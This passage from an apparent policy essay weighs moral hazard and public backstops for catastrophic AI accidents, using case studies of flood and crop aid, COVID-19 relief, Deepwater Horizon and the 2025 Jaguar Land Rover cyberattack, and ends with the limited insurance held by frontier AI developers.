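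Aid continued anyway. Michel-Kerjan and Volkman Wise report that taxpayers spent $89 billion on relief after the 2005 hurricane season, more than the flood program and private wind insurers paid out together. MoneyGeek's *How FEMA Became America's De Facto Flood Insurance* (2026) identifies states that have received substantial federal aid after floods since 2020 although less than 1% of properties had federal flood insurance. The aid totals include money for public works, which household insurance would not have covered, so they overstate how much aid replaced insurance.

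The history of crop insurance is even more discouraging. In 1980 Congress replaced a standing program of free disaster payments with greatly expanded crop insurance. Over the next nine years it still gave farmers $6.9 billion in disaster payments, in addition to $4.3 billion in insurance payouts.

In 1994 Congress tried harder to end ad hoc disaster aid for farmers. It required farmers who received other federal support to take basic insurance, and it made disaster aid compete with other spending under the budget limits. Representative Larry Combest told the House that this meant "an end to emergency spending for agricultural disasters". Congress dropped the insurance requirement after a year, and in 1998 it exempted disaster aid from the budget limits again. It created a standing aid program in 2008, but the ad hoc payments continued.

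Congress subsidized crop insurance and attached conditions to it, but still could not stop itself from paying additional aid. An explicit backstop for AI might have the same problem, especially if it left out many of the people an accident could hurt. Without crop insurance, though, Congress would probably still have paid aid, and insured farmers at least needed less of it. Expected aid also does not always make people insure much less. *Crop Insurance Implications of Permanently Authorizing the Emergency Relief Program* simulated what corn and soybean farmers would do if Congress made a recent ad hoc aid program permanent, and found only very modest effects on their choice of coverage.

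### Households and large companies

Flood victims and farmers resemble an AI developer's customers more than the developer. In the example of a two-week failure of card payments, the shops could not have prevented the failure, but they could have insured against lost sales. The flood and crop studies suggest that shops that expected aid would buy somewhat less insurance. A government could limit this effect by requiring shops that accept aid to insure in future, as it does with people who accept flood grants.

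An AI developer's precautions matter far more than its insurance, but the evidence on how expected aid affects precautions is weaker and more mixed than the evidence on insurance. German homeowners who expected aid took more precautions, New Yorkers who expected it took fewer, and American farmers may have made slightly less effort.

A large company, such as an AI developer, might respond more strongly to expected aid than a household does. FEMA's household grants could not exceed $31,900 in 2012, and most were far smaller, so they were a poor substitute for insurance on a house. A government rescue, by contrast, could cover most of what a developer owed. The developer can also pay people to estimate the chance of a rescue, and it can raise that chance by making more hospitals and banks depend on its products.

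Many households don't seem to weigh expected aid when they decide whether to insure. In German states where flood cover was once compulsory or a standard part of home insurance, homeowners were still about 17 percentage points more likely to have it some 20 years after that ended. This gap is almost twice the one Andor and colleagues linked to expected aid, which suggests that many people just keep the policy they have.

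Other differences could make an AI company respond less than farmers do to the prospect of aid. A farmer who receives disaster aid keeps the farm, but when the government rescued Fannie Mae, shareholders lost almost everything and the chief executive lost his job. Farmers had also seen Congress pay disaster aid every year for two decades. No AI developer has seen the government rescue a competitor after a catastrophe, so its managers would have much less evidence that a rescue would come.

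## COVID-19: uninsured losses and improvised support

Many flood victims and farmers had declined insurance they could have bought. By contrast, many owners whose businesses were shut by the COVID-19 pandemic in March 2020 had insurance against a forced closure, but it didn't cover a virus. Ann Cantrell, who owns a gift shop in Brooklyn, paid $6,182.53 a year for a policy she thought would replace up to 12 months of income. Her shop closed for more than three months and her insurer paid nothing, according to her testimony in the House Financial Services Committee's *Insuring Against a Pandemic* (2023), the record of a hearing in November 2020. The government lent her $58,000, though it hadn't promised her any help.

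### Why the insurance didn't pay

*Business interruption insurance* replaces income that a business loses when it has to close, usually after something like a fire. The House Financial Services Committee's *Insuring against a Pandemic* (2020), a staff memo for the same hearing, cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of US businesses had it. Many policies excluded viruses, which insurers had begun doing after the SARS outbreak of 2002. In 2006, an industry body that drafts standard policies issued wording that excluded losses from any virus or bacterium that can cause illness.

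Where a policy lacked that wording, insurers argued that a virus does not cause the direct physical loss or damage to property that business interruption cover normally requires. By July 2020, businesses had made more than 184,000 claims related to COVID-19, and insurers had paid less than 1% of them. That count was early, but US appeals courts later mostly agreed with the insurers. In Britain, some policies covered closures caused by disease, and in January 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled for policyholders on many of the disputed wordings.

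Trout lists business interruption among the types of insurance where insurers failed to price in a pandemic, partly because they relied on exclusions that courts later rejected. This description fits Britain better than the United States, where insurers had recognized the risk by 2006 and mostly excluded it from their policies.

Legislators in ten states introduced bills to make insurers pay anyway, but none became law. The rating agency AM Best estimated that two months of such payments could use up as much as half of the industry's capital, which also has to cover fires and hurricanes.

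Could insurers have sold the missing cover for a higher price? Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a fire this year that would cost $100,000. On average, ten shops burn and the insurer pays $1 million. The chance of more than 20 fires is below 1 in 500, so $2 million is enough for almost any year. If investors want an extra 5% a year on money that they keep ready for claims, the insurer must collect:

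*$1 million + 0.05 × $2 million = $1.1 million*

That is $1,100 per shop. Now suppose the shops face the same 1% chance of the same loss, but from a pandemic that closes all of them together. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but once in a hundred years the insurer owes $100 million, so it must collect:

*$1 million + 0.05 × $100 million = $6 million*

Each shop now pays $6,000 to insure against an average loss of $1,000, and most would probably decline.

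A hurricane insurer can spread much of its risk by also insuring people who live far from the storm. Brian Kuhlmann, who spoke for two insurance trade groups at the hearing, said this was impossible with a pandemic because it hits tens of millions of businesses at once. One of the groups estimated that paying every business's losses, regardless of exclusions, would cost $1 trillion a month.

Insurers covered some pandemic losses, especially for canceled events. They could afford to insure a few large events, but not every shop in the country. Canceling the Tokyo Olympics outright would have cost them an estimated $2 billion.

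### Loans for almost every small business

Cantrell's $58,000 came from the Paycheck Protection Program, which Congress created on March 27, 2020. Firms with fewer than 500 employees could borrow up to ten weeks of payroll, to a maximum of $10 million. The government forgave the loan if the firm spent the money on wages and bills such as rent, kept its staff, and did not cut wages by more than a quarter. In June, after most of the first loans had gone out, Congress loosened these conditions. For instance, a firm that had lost staff could still have its loan forgiven if it rehired people later in the year or showed that lockdowns had made a full return to business impossible.

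Banks made the Paycheck Protection Program loans, so the money went out quickly. *The $800 Billion Paycheck Protection Program* (Autor, Cho and colleagues, 2022) estimates that firms employing 94% of small-business workers took a loan. Lending totaled about $800 billion by mid-2021.

With nearly every small firm in the program, it is hard to know what would have happened without it. Autor and colleagues used the size limit, comparing firms of 401 to 500 employees with firms of 501 to 600, most of which could not apply. Employment fell in parallel until the loans began. A month later it had fallen about 4% less at the smaller firms, but the gap had disappeared by September. Extended to all borrowers, these results imply that the loans made in 2020 saved 1.98 million job-years, a job-year being one job for one year. The cost of each was:

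*$510 billion ÷ 1.98 million ≈ $258,000*

Businesses with under 50 employees seem to have gained more, perhaps because they had less cash. Autor and colleagues found that five weeks after a loan, employment at early borrowers of this size was about 12% higher than at late ones. Including that effect raises the total to 3.0 million job-years and lowers the cost to $169,000 per job-year. A saved job paid about $58,200 a year including benefits, so even on this estimate the government spent almost three times what the worker received.

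The other 66% to 77% of the money went to business owners and to their suppliers, landlords and lenders. Households in the top fifth by income received about 72% of the total. This money was transferred rather than simply wasted, and some of it kept businesses open and mortgages paid. But the estimates may overstate the program's effect on jobs, because they assume that the effect faded gradually until June 2021, and Autor and colleagues could not detect a clear effect after July 2020.

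In 2021 Congress tried to be more selective by offering second loans only to firms that had lost revenue. These loans seem to have saved no jobs, probably because the recovery was already under way. Autor and colleagues therefore defend the decision to put speed first in 2020. The United States had no administrative system that could tell which small firms were in trouble, and building one would have taken months. Canada was able to limit its wage subsidy to employers whose revenue had dropped by 30%.

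The American program was thus expensive mostly because the government was unprepared. If card payments failed for two weeks, a government might end up paying every shop unless it could already check shops' weekly sales and compensate only the ones that lost money.

### Grants for airlines, and loans few of them wanted

The GAO, the congressional audit agency, reported that US airlines carried 96% fewer passengers in April 2020 than a year earlier. Congress, which had also rescued the airlines in 2001, provided $63 billion over three rounds to help them and their contractors meet payroll. The Treasury paid out $59 billion of it, according to CBO's *The Treasury's Assistance to the Airline Industry and National Security Businesses* (2026). The four largest airlines got $42.8 billion.

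In return, airlines agreed not to lay off workers or cut their pay for a set period. They also had to limit executives' pay and suspend dividends and share buybacks. Passenger airlines that received more than $100 million had to repay 30% of the excess over ten years, and publicly traded ones gave the Treasury warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. For American Airlines' first $6 billion, the debt was:

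*0.3 × ($6 billion − $0.1 billion) ≈ $1.8 billion*

American never had to repay the other $4.2 billion. It owed 1% interest on its debt for the first five years, and the warrants were initially worth 10% of the debt, or about $180 million. In 2024 the Treasury auctioned nearly all the warrants it had received under the payroll program for $483 million, less than 1% of what the program had paid out.

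Congress also authorized up to $29 billion of loans to airlines and related businesses, on much stricter terms. Borrowers had to show that they could not get credit elsewhere, and the Treasury tried to set interest rates that reflected each loan's risk. Borrowing totaled less than $2 billion. United arranged to borrow up to $7.5 billion but drew only $520 million and soon repaid it. Stronger airlines such as Delta and Southwest took none of the loans, which the news site Semafor describes as expensive. Several airlines instead raised over $50 billion from private lenders.

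Companies took almost all of the nearly free money but very little of the money offered at a realistic price. An AI developer that could choose between paying for a backstop and hoping for a free rescue would have the same reason to decline the backstop.

CBO credits the aid with making bankruptcies less likely and stabilizing employment, which still fell by 17% in 2020. It also suggests that the large airlines might have borrowed more privately or renegotiated their debts in bankruptcy, though not all at once.

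Some of the hurried spending is hard to explain. The Treasury lent $736 million to businesses that were supposed to be critical to national security, and $700 million of that went to Yellow, a trucking company. A congressional oversight commission doubted that Yellow qualified. Yellow went bankrupt in 2023 and repaid the loan by selling assets, but the government's stake of almost 30% in the company became worthless.

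### Bonds that the Fed hardly had to buy

The Federal Reserve helped large companies in a cheaper and less visible way. Investors had almost stopped buying corporate bonds by mid-March 2020. On March 23 the Fed announced that it would buy some, which it had not done in the 2008 crisis. It later capped these purchases at $750 billion, and the Treasury put up money to absorb the first losses. CBO's *Risk Sharing in the Federal Reserve's Emergency Lending Facilities* examines this kind of arrangement.

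In the end the Fed bought only about $14 billion of bonds and bond funds, and most of the effect came from the announcement. The extra interest that financially sound companies paid over the Treasury's rate fell from about 4 percentage points to about 2 by the end of April, before the Fed had bought anything. Lawmakers had expected that Boeing might need a government loan, but on April 30 it sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors instead.

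Henry Paulson had tried the same approach with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008. It worked better in 2020, probably in part because most of the companies were healthy and investors mainly feared that nobody else would buy. The Fed had less success with its Main Street program, which lent to riskier medium-sized firms. GAO's *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026) reports that borrowers repaid 70% of the program's 1,830 loans in full, but 16% ended in losses or in sales at a loss.

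The Fed bought companies' bonds on the open market without requiring those companies to keep their workers, stop paying dividends or pay a fee. Many other companies also borrowed more cheaply as a result, without paying a fee or dealing with the Fed. Investors now have reason to expect similar purchases in another panic. That expectation is an implicit backstop for any large company with a good credit rating, and it could lower an AI developer's borrowing costs even if no official mentions AI.

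### Were the airlines careless?

Over the previous decade, the biggest US airlines had spent 96% of their free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) buying back their own shares, according to Bloomberg. The four largest had spent roughly $40 billion, about as much as they then received in payroll support. Critics concluded that the airlines had paid out their savings because they expected taxpayers to replace the money.

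The airlines' defenders replied that no company could be expected to hold enough cash to survive losing nearly all its customers. Holding that much for decades is expensive, and shareholders can usually find a better use for the money. Buybacks were also common at companies with no history of rescues, so they are weak evidence that airlines were counting on one. Evidence that airlines kept less cash than equally risky companies with no hope of rescue would be stronger.

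But the defense explains only why the airlines ran short of money, not why taxpayers should have protected their shareholders. The best argument against letting the airlines go bankrupt, as the government had let United do in 2002, was that too many of them would have needed to file at the same time.

R.J. Lehmann, an insurance researcher who often warns about moral hazard, told the House subcommittee that he saw none in a government backstop for business interruption, because a business can do nothing to avoid a pandemic. He also opposed risk-based pricing, which would have charged restaurants and churches the most and technology firms the least, even though officials wanted restaurants to close and needed them to be able to afford to. He said he would worry about moral hazard in a liability backstop, because liability insurance prices encourage businesses to protect their customers and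 workers.

An AI developer controls much of the risk, so it falls on the liability side of that line. The airlines' defense fits the developer's customers much better, and perhaps also a competitor whose sales collapse after another developer's accident.

The complaint about buybacks applies in part to AI developers. A developer that kept more cash would have more to pay victims, although the cash would not make its models safer, just as more cash would not have stopped the pandemic. A developer that spends all its money on computing power can end up as judgment-proof as one that gives it to shareholders, especially if nobody wants to buy its data centers after the accident.

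### Plans for the next pandemic

Representative Carolyn Maloney argued at the hearing that Congress should set terms in advance because "We know the Federal Government will step in during the next crisis." Her Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, introduced in May 2020, copied the terrorism program. Two trade groups for insurers preferred their own Business Continuity Protection Program, and the insurer Chubb offered a compromise.

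| | Maloney's bill | Insurers' plan | Chubb's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who bears losses** | Insurers and government, up to $750 billion a year | Government | Insurers bear $30 billion at first and $60 billion later, and the government most of the rest |
| **What businesses pay** | Premiums set by insurers | Subsidized premiums | Small firms pay only for the insurers' share, larger firms pay market rates |
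| **How they get paid** | Ordinary claims | Automatically, up to 80% of revenue for three months | Automatically for small firms, up to three months of payroll plus other costs |

Under the insurers' plan, a declaration of emergency would have triggered payment without proof of damage, which would have avoided disputes like Cantrell's. The plan could also have paid businesses that lost little, as the Paycheck Protection Program did, although these businesses would at least have paid a premium.

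Losses of $1 trillion a month would exceed the ceiling in Maloney's bill within a month. Representative Steve Stivers suggested that insurers would then be liable for the rest until they went bankrupt, and he thought almost no insurers would take part.

The bill never reached a vote of the full House. Maloney introduced it again in 2021, but it failed again, and Congress did not adopt the other plans either. Congress had less urgent reason to act than after September 11, because lenders didn't generally demand pandemic cover as they had demanded terrorism cover. The improvised aid may also have weakened the campaign for a backstop, since businesses that had just received aid for free had less reason to lobby for insurance they would have to pay for.

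Britain created two narrow schemes for industries where a lack of insurance had stopped work. In 2020 it set aside £500 million to compensate film and television producers if COVID-19 interrupted filming, and charged them a fee. In September 2021 it began reinsuring live events, with about £750 million of cover. Organizers paid 5% of the value they insured, but they could claim only if new government restrictions made the event illegal, not if performers fell sick or tickets sold poorly. Both schemes had closed by the end of 2022.

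Neither country appears to have a standing pandemic backstop for businesses in 2026, so owners would again depend on what their governments improvise.

### One model, many customers

Losses are *correlated* when one event tends to cause many of them at once. Shops in different countries rarely burn down on the same day, but if they all use the same AI model, a faulty update could stop them all within an hour. Spreading policies around the world would then give an insurer little protection.

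Insurers can sometimes cover correlated losses. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Trout puts the insured losses at $400 million to $1.5 billion and reports that premiums did not rise much afterwards. But CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, and customers could repair their machines. If an AI model leaked patients' records or corrupted years of bank data, withdrawing the model would not undo the harm.

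Insurers may also miss a correlation between risks until it causes losses. Companies that sold cyber insurance in 2020 had not considered that a pandemic would send employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and a surge of attacks followed. An insurer with separate policies for hospitals, banks and shops could likewise overlook that they all rely on the same AI model, although some insurers have begun to exclude AI losses.

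AI customers do have an option that no one has in a pandemic, which is to depend on different things. Suppose the 1,000 shops divide themselves evenly among five AI models, and each model has a separate 1% chance of a failure that costs every shop using it $100,000. The average loss is still $1 million a year, but one failure now costs $20 million, and the chance of two in the same year is about 1 in 1,000. If the insurer keeps $20 million ready, it must collect:

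*$1 million + 0.05 × $20 million = $2 million*

The premium falls from $6,000 per shop to $2,000, but only if the models fail separately. If all five share a weakness, perhaps because their developers used similar data and methods, the insurer needs $100 million again. An insurer that wasn't sure whether they did would probably charge the higher premium, or exclude the loss and leave it to the government.

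## Disasters centred on one company: Deepwater Horizon and Jaguar Land Rover

Governments had no company to bill for the damage from COVID-19. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010 and the hack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) in 2025 each centred on one company, and both hurt thousands of other businesses. The US government demanded money for the spill from BP, a British oil company that had made about $17 billion in profit the year before, while the British government helped JLR to borrow after the hack.

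### Why BP paid more than the legal limit

On April 20, 2010, gas from a BP well off Louisiana exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that BP was leasing from the contractor Transocean. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Fishing crews lost much of their season, and tourists stayed away from the coast.

The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required BP to pay the whole cost of removing the oil. For other damage, such as lost income and harm to wildlife, the act capped BP's liability at $75 million, which would have been very little for a coast with hundreds of thousands of claimants.

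BP had good reasons not to rely on the cap. The cap did not apply if gross negligence or a breach of federal safety rules had caused the spill, and it did not limit fines or claims under state law. BP's American business also depended on federal leases and permits. Within weeks of the spill, BP promised to pay all legitimate claims, and in October 2010 it told a federal court that it would not invoke the cap. A judge ruled in 2014 that BP had been grossly negligent, so the cap would probably not have protected it.

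Several senators tried to raise the cap on oil spill liability to $10 billion and apply the new limit to the Deepwater Horizon spill. Their bill, the Big Oil Bailout Prevention Liability Act, never passed. After September 11, Congress had moved in the opposite direction by retroactively capping the airlines' liability. Unlike the airlines, which hijackers had attacked, BP looked responsible for its own disaster.

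### The $20 billion fund

On June 16, 2010, after a meeting with President Barack Obama at the White House, BP agreed to put $20 billion into a fund for claims. It would pay in installments through 2013 and pledge American assets as security. It also canceled three quarterly dividends. The $20 billion did not limit what BP might owe.

Kenneth Feinberg, who had run the September 11 fund, decided the first claims, but this time the company paid rather than taxpayers. Over about 18 months, his office paid roughly $6 billion to more than 220,000 people and businesses. A court-supervised settlement then took over. As in 2001, people who accepted a final payment generally gave up their right to sue.

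Obama was angry with BP but did not want it to fail. He called it "a strong and viable company" and said it was in everyone's interest for it to remain so. A bankrupt BP would have paid its victims less, and later. Paying in installments gave BP time to raise cash, and it sold about $38 billion of assets over the next few years.

BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other crimes in 2012 and agreed to pay $4 billion. In 2016 a court approved a $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government, five states and local governments. By early 2018 BP put the total cost of the spill at about $65 billion before tax.

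Taxpayers carried some of that, because companies can usually deduct the cost of compensation from their taxable profits. The 2016 settlement labeled only $5.5 billion as a penalty that BP could not deduct. If BP deducted the rest at the 35% tax rate then in force, it would save:

*0.35 × ($20.8 billion − $5.5 billion) ≈ $5.4 billion*

Any company can use this deduction, so it was not a rescue, but it did reduce BP's cost below the headline figure.

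### Who fought the spill

The Coast Guard directed the response, which involved about 47,000 people at its peak. Federal agencies drew money from a fund financed by an oil tax and then billed BP. Trout concludes from what he calls a "cursory look" that public charity was quite limited, but adds that the companies at fault clearly relied on the government's emergency services and money, even if they eventually paid it back.

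BP's payments covered the cost of fighting this spill, but not the cost of keeping ships and trained crews ready in years without spills. A company that expects the Coast Guard to respond benefits from that readiness because it can keep less equipment of its own. Trout suggests giving some emergency work to private insurers, as the US does for nuclear power, where insurers have staff ready to handle claims and provide immediate relief.

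The government relied on BP too, because it had no equipment of its own that could seal a well almost a mile under water. BP and its contractors did the work while federal officials and scientists supervised. Closing BP in May 2010 would have made the leak harder to stop. After an AI accident, the people who trained the model may likewise be the only ones who can quickly work out what it is doing. A government might therefore have to keep a developer running through the emergency, even if it intends to punish the developer afterwards.

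BP's case also shows that refusing to bail companies out may not be enough to make them careful. BP was grossly negligent even though it had little reason to think that the US government would pay for a spill and had plenty of money to lose. Companies that don't expect a rescue have one less reason to be careless, but their managers can still underestimate a risk or save money in ways that make an unexpected disaster more likely.

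### If the operator had been small

Suppose the well had belonged to a company with only $2 billion. BP spent more than $14 billion on the response and cleanup alone, and the federal spill fund could pay at most $1 billion for any one spill. The shortfall would have been:

*$14 billion − $2 billion − $1 billion = $11 billion*

This leaves nothing for fishing crews or hotels. Other companies might have contributed, since BP's two partners in the well eventually paid BP about $5 billion. But Transocean asked a court to limit its liability to about $27 million under an 1851 shipping law, so nobody could have counted on quick or complete payment.

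The government could hardly have left the oil in the water, so taxpayers would probably have paid for most of the cleanup. Local businesses would have depended on Congress for relief. The government would probably have let the operator go bankrupt, because other companies could drill in its place.

Something similar happened in Canada in 2013, when a runaway oil train exploded in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and killed 47 people. The small railway that ran the train had C$25 million of liability insurance and filed for bankruptcy about a month later. The Canadian and Quebec governments paid for much of the cleanup. About two dozen other companies accused of sharing the blame put roughly C$450 million into a settlement. A new owner bought the railway and kept trains running on the line.

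When the company at fault can't pay, the government may spend a lot without bailing anyone out. The company's owners still lose their whole investment, but a company that can't pay for all the damage it might cause has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. US law did not correct for this before the 2010 spill, because it did not require any offshore operator to show that it could pay more than $150 million.

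### Five weeks without cars

Hackers attacked JLR on August 31, 2025. The company stopped production at its British factories for five weeks, according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*. Production returned to normal only in mid-November (JLR, 2026). Suppliers that made parts for its cars had nobody to sell them to.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that grades cyberattacks, put the attack's cost to the British economy at about £1.9 billion (range £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion). The attack hurt more than 5,000 other organizations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. The Centre expected JLR to bear over half of the cost, which leaves an average of less than £190,000 for each of the others. This average hides large differences, because a supplier that sells almost everything to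 JLR can run out of cash while one with many customers is barely affected. The total may also be somewhat too high, since the Centre thought a full recovery could take until January 2026.

The stoppage was large enough to show up in national statistics. The Office for National Statistics reported that British motor vehicle output fell by 28.6% in September, which took 0.17 percentage points off that month's GDP. GDP fell by only 0.1% in total. However, the restructuring of a commercial vehicle plant explains part of the drop in vehicle output.

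JLR apparently had no insurance against the attack. Insurance Times (2025) relayed a report, based on three senior people in the insurance market, that JLR had been negotiating a cyber policy but had not completed it before the attack. The report is plausible but unconfirmed, as JLR declined to comment.

### A guarantee outside the rules

JLR asked UK Export Finance, the government agency that supports British exporters, to guarantee a loan of up to £1.5 billion over five years. Under this type of guarantee, one of the agency's standard products, banks lend to an exporter and the government promises to cover most of their loss if the exporter doesn't repay.

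On September 25, Tim Reid, chief executive of UK Export Finance, wrote to the business secretary, Peter Kyle, about the new guarantee for JLR. Reid considered the risk acceptable and expected the agency to receive an adequate premium. But the agency already had money at risk with JLR, and the guarantee would leave it with a very large exposure to one company at a very uncertain time. This would exceed the limits the agency had agreed with the Treasury, so it needed a written instruction to go ahead (UK Export Finance, 2025).

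Kyle gave the instruction the next day, citing the national interest in his reply, *UK Export Finance (UKEF) Support for Jaguar Land Rover (JLR)* (Kyle, 2025). JLR employed 34,000 people in Britain, and its suppliers employed about 120,000 more, many of them at small firms that could not survive without it. The government announced the guarantee on September 28. Ministers normally give Parliament 14 sitting days to consider such a commitment, but McDonald (2025) explained in *UK Export Finance Contingent Liability* that the need was too urgent to wait.

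This was an ad hoc rescue in the terms used here, although it used an existing program that charged for its support. Within a day, ministers set aside the program's rule on how much to risk on one company. US officials had done much the same with the limit on deposit insurance in 2023.

### A loan that JLR did not use

The guarantee had caused taxpayers no loss by the summer of 2026, because JLR had not borrowed the money. JLR (2026) listed the loan as undrawn on June 30, 2026, nine months after the announcement. It had also been undrawn at the end of December and the end of March.

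As with the bank rescues of 2008, a lucky outcome doesn't show that the protection was free. The banks would carry £300 million of the risk themselves, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State relating to the loan guarantee* (2025), a summary of Kyle's reasons on a site that follows parliamentary documents. That leaves £1.2 billion with the government. Suppose there was a 5% chance that JLR would borrow everything and default, and that the government would then recover half of its money. Its expected loss would be:

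*0.05 × 0.5 × £1.2 billion = £30 million*

If the premium was worth less than that, taxpayers subsidised JLR. Kyle insisted that the guarantee was "neither a grant nor a subsidy" and that the agency priced it commercially. Reid's letter supports him but does not give the size of the premium. JLR may also have owed much less than the full premium if the charge depended on how much it borrowed.

JLR probably did not need the guarantee to stay in business. It had signed a £2 billion emergency credit line with banks on September 22, as JLR (2025) reported, three days before Reid wrote to Kyle. In 2026 it arranged another £2 billion from banks over five years, at an expected interest rate of about 5.3%, according to Outlook Business. The first group of banks may have lent more readily because they expected the government to help. But JLR had £3 billion in cash at the end of September, so it was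 not about to collapse.

An unused guarantee can still help, as the Federal Reserve's promise to buy corporate bonds did in 2020. JLR's guarantee may likewise have reassured suppliers and banks, or let JLR spend its own cash more freely. JLR set up a £500 million scheme to finance its suppliers, according to JEC's *JLR Reports Q2 FY26 Results*, a car club's summary. But the evidence that the guarantee had any such effect is much weaker than the evidence for the Fed's promise.

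### Did the guarantee reward being uninsured?

Jamie MacColl, a cyber security researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, warned that other companies might now skip cyber insurance or spend less on security. He called this "the real moral hazard issue", as quoted in RUSI's *‘Moral hazard’ warning after £1.5bn government loan guarantee for JLR* (2025). Clark made the same complaint in the Spectator, a British magazine, writing that companies learn from a rescue that the government will pay.

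The guarantee did not cover JLR's losses as insurance would have, because JLR had to repay whatever it borrowed. JLR spent £196 million dealing with the attack in the first quarter affected, and JLR (2026) reported another £64 million in the next, on top of lost sales. If the guarantee had cut the interest rate on the full £1.5 billion by one percentage point, JLR would have saved £75 million over five years, before paying the premium. That is a small fraction of the roughly £1 billion or more that the Cyber Monitoring Centre expected the attack to cost JLR.

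A company that compared JLR's experience with an insurance policy would still have good reason to buy the policy. This is consistent with the weak effect of loans in the US flood studies. The guarantee would weaken incentives much more at a company that expected to go bankrupt without it, because the guarantee would save the owners' whole investment.

The guarantee also can't explain why JLR lacked insurance. According to a City AM article quoted in The Week's *Jaguar Land Rover’s cyber bailout*, the government had never before supported a company after a cyberattack. Any moral hazard would affect companies that now expect the same treatment. RUSI's *Jaguar Land Rover Bailout Shows Rising Cost of Cybercrime* (2025) quotes MacColl, who thought most of them would be wrong to expect it because JLR's suppliers had voters in an unusually large number of parliamentary constituencies. AI developers,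 however, may have customers in every constituency.

Beauceron Security's *Are nations ready to be the cybersecurity insurers of last resort?* reports a different objection from Ciaran Martin, who chairs the Cyber Monitoring Centre's technical committee. Speaking personally, he called the guarantee "an unfortunate precedent" because the government had stepped in without clear criteria. Clear criteria could stop most companies from expecting help. But companies that met the criteria would know exactly what to count on, so the government would need to attach conditions, such as a minimum standard of security.

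Kyle's main defense was that letting the suppliers collapse would cost far more than the guarantee put at risk. That explains why the government wanted to help suppliers, but not why it should do so through JLR. He defended going through JLR by arguing that checking thousands of suppliers would take too long, many small ones would fail the agency's credit tests, and JLR knew its suppliers better than officials did.

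Those are reasonable arguments for speed, but the government did not require JLR to borrow the money or to pass any of it on. According to Beyond the Vote (2025), Parliament's Business and Trade Committee asked how ministers would know whether help reached the suppliers of JLR's suppliers, and found their answer insufficient. JLR did not draw on the loan, so suppliers can only have benefited from it indirectly. If the government had had a quick way to check each firm's lost sales, it could have lent to the suppliers and left JLR to borrow from its banks.

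### Fault, solvency and dependence

Much of the difference between these cases seems to come from whether the company could pay and how much other firms depended on it. By comparison, AIG, the insurer that the US government rescued in 2008, could not pay, and other firms depended on it.

| | Company could pay | Company could not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Others could manage without it** | BP paid for cleanup and victims | The Lac-Mégantic railway went bankrupt, and governments helped the town |
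| **Others depended on it** | JLR got a loan guarantee and bore its own losses | AIG got a rescue that protected its creditors |

Four cases can't prove a rule, and sorting them into boxes simplifies them. British pension funds relied on BP's dividends, for example, and some of BP's suppliers would have suffered if it had failed. But neither group depended on BP's daily operations as JLR's suppliers depended on JLR's.

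Blame may affect how harshly a government treats a company it rescues more than whether it offers a rescue at all. BP's guilt did give victims a legal claim and make public support for the company almost unthinkable. But AIG had also caused many of its own problems, and the US government still rescued it. In return, the government took almost 80% of the company and replaced its chief executive. JLR, which ministers described as a victim, kept its owners and managers and faced few conditions.

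Public anger can also lead to stricter rules for the whole industry. After the 2010 explosion, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for several months, even for companies that had done nothing wrong. Trout argues that people who expect such a backlash after an AI disaster should think a bailout less likely, because the two are to some extent mutually exclusive. That holds for a company the economy can do without, but in 2008 the US government rescued banks and then passed much stricter laws to regulate them.

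An AI developer could be as much at fault as BP and as hard to do without as JLR. If it could pay for the damage, as BP did, the government could demand compensation while keeping the developer's services running. But the worst AI disasters could cost more than any developer owns, which would make AIG the closer comparison.

It might also take years to establish who was to blame. If criminals used a developer's model to shut down a payment network, the developer could call itself a victim, as JLR could. Its critics would reply that weak safeguards had made the attack possible. A court might eventually agree with the critics, as one did with BP's more than four years after the explosion, but ministers would have to decide about a rescue within days.

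## Frontier AI developers: who would pay, and who expects to be rescued

If ministers had only days to decide on a rescue, they would want to know how much of the damage others could pay for. Suppose a popular AI model malfunctions and corrupts records at thousands of banks, hospitals and shops, causing $100 billion of damage, about three times what the September 11 attacks cost insurers. The developer's insurance would normally pay first, and then the developer itself. Customers' insurance would cover some of what remained, and the victims would bear the rest unless the government helped them.

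### Insurance for a fraction of the loss

OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of insurance, or 0.3% of the loss. The figure comes from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by CSIS, a Washington think tank that wants AI to be easier to insure. Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

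A developer could not easily buy much more coverage. Insurers that specialize in AI offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. General business policies can pay more, but Trout thinks they almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure. If hackers working for a foreign government used a model to crash a payment network, an insurer could cite both exclusions.

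Policies also limit what insurers pay for a single error, however many people sue. Trout gives the example of a company with a limit of $5 million per claim whose data breach leads to 50 lawsuits. Its insurer would owe at most $5 million in total. One faulty update to an AI model could also count as a single error, even if it hurt thousands of businesses.

In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning appeared in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (reported in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic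 warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these filings, partly to keep shareholders from later suing them for hiding one, so the warning is not a forecast. But it is consistent with Trout's estimate that no company has more than $20 billion of insurance cover. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of capital to absorb unexpected losses, so a $100 billion loss would use up about 9% of it. They could probably pay that much once, but they haven't sold anyone a policy that large.

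### The developer's own money

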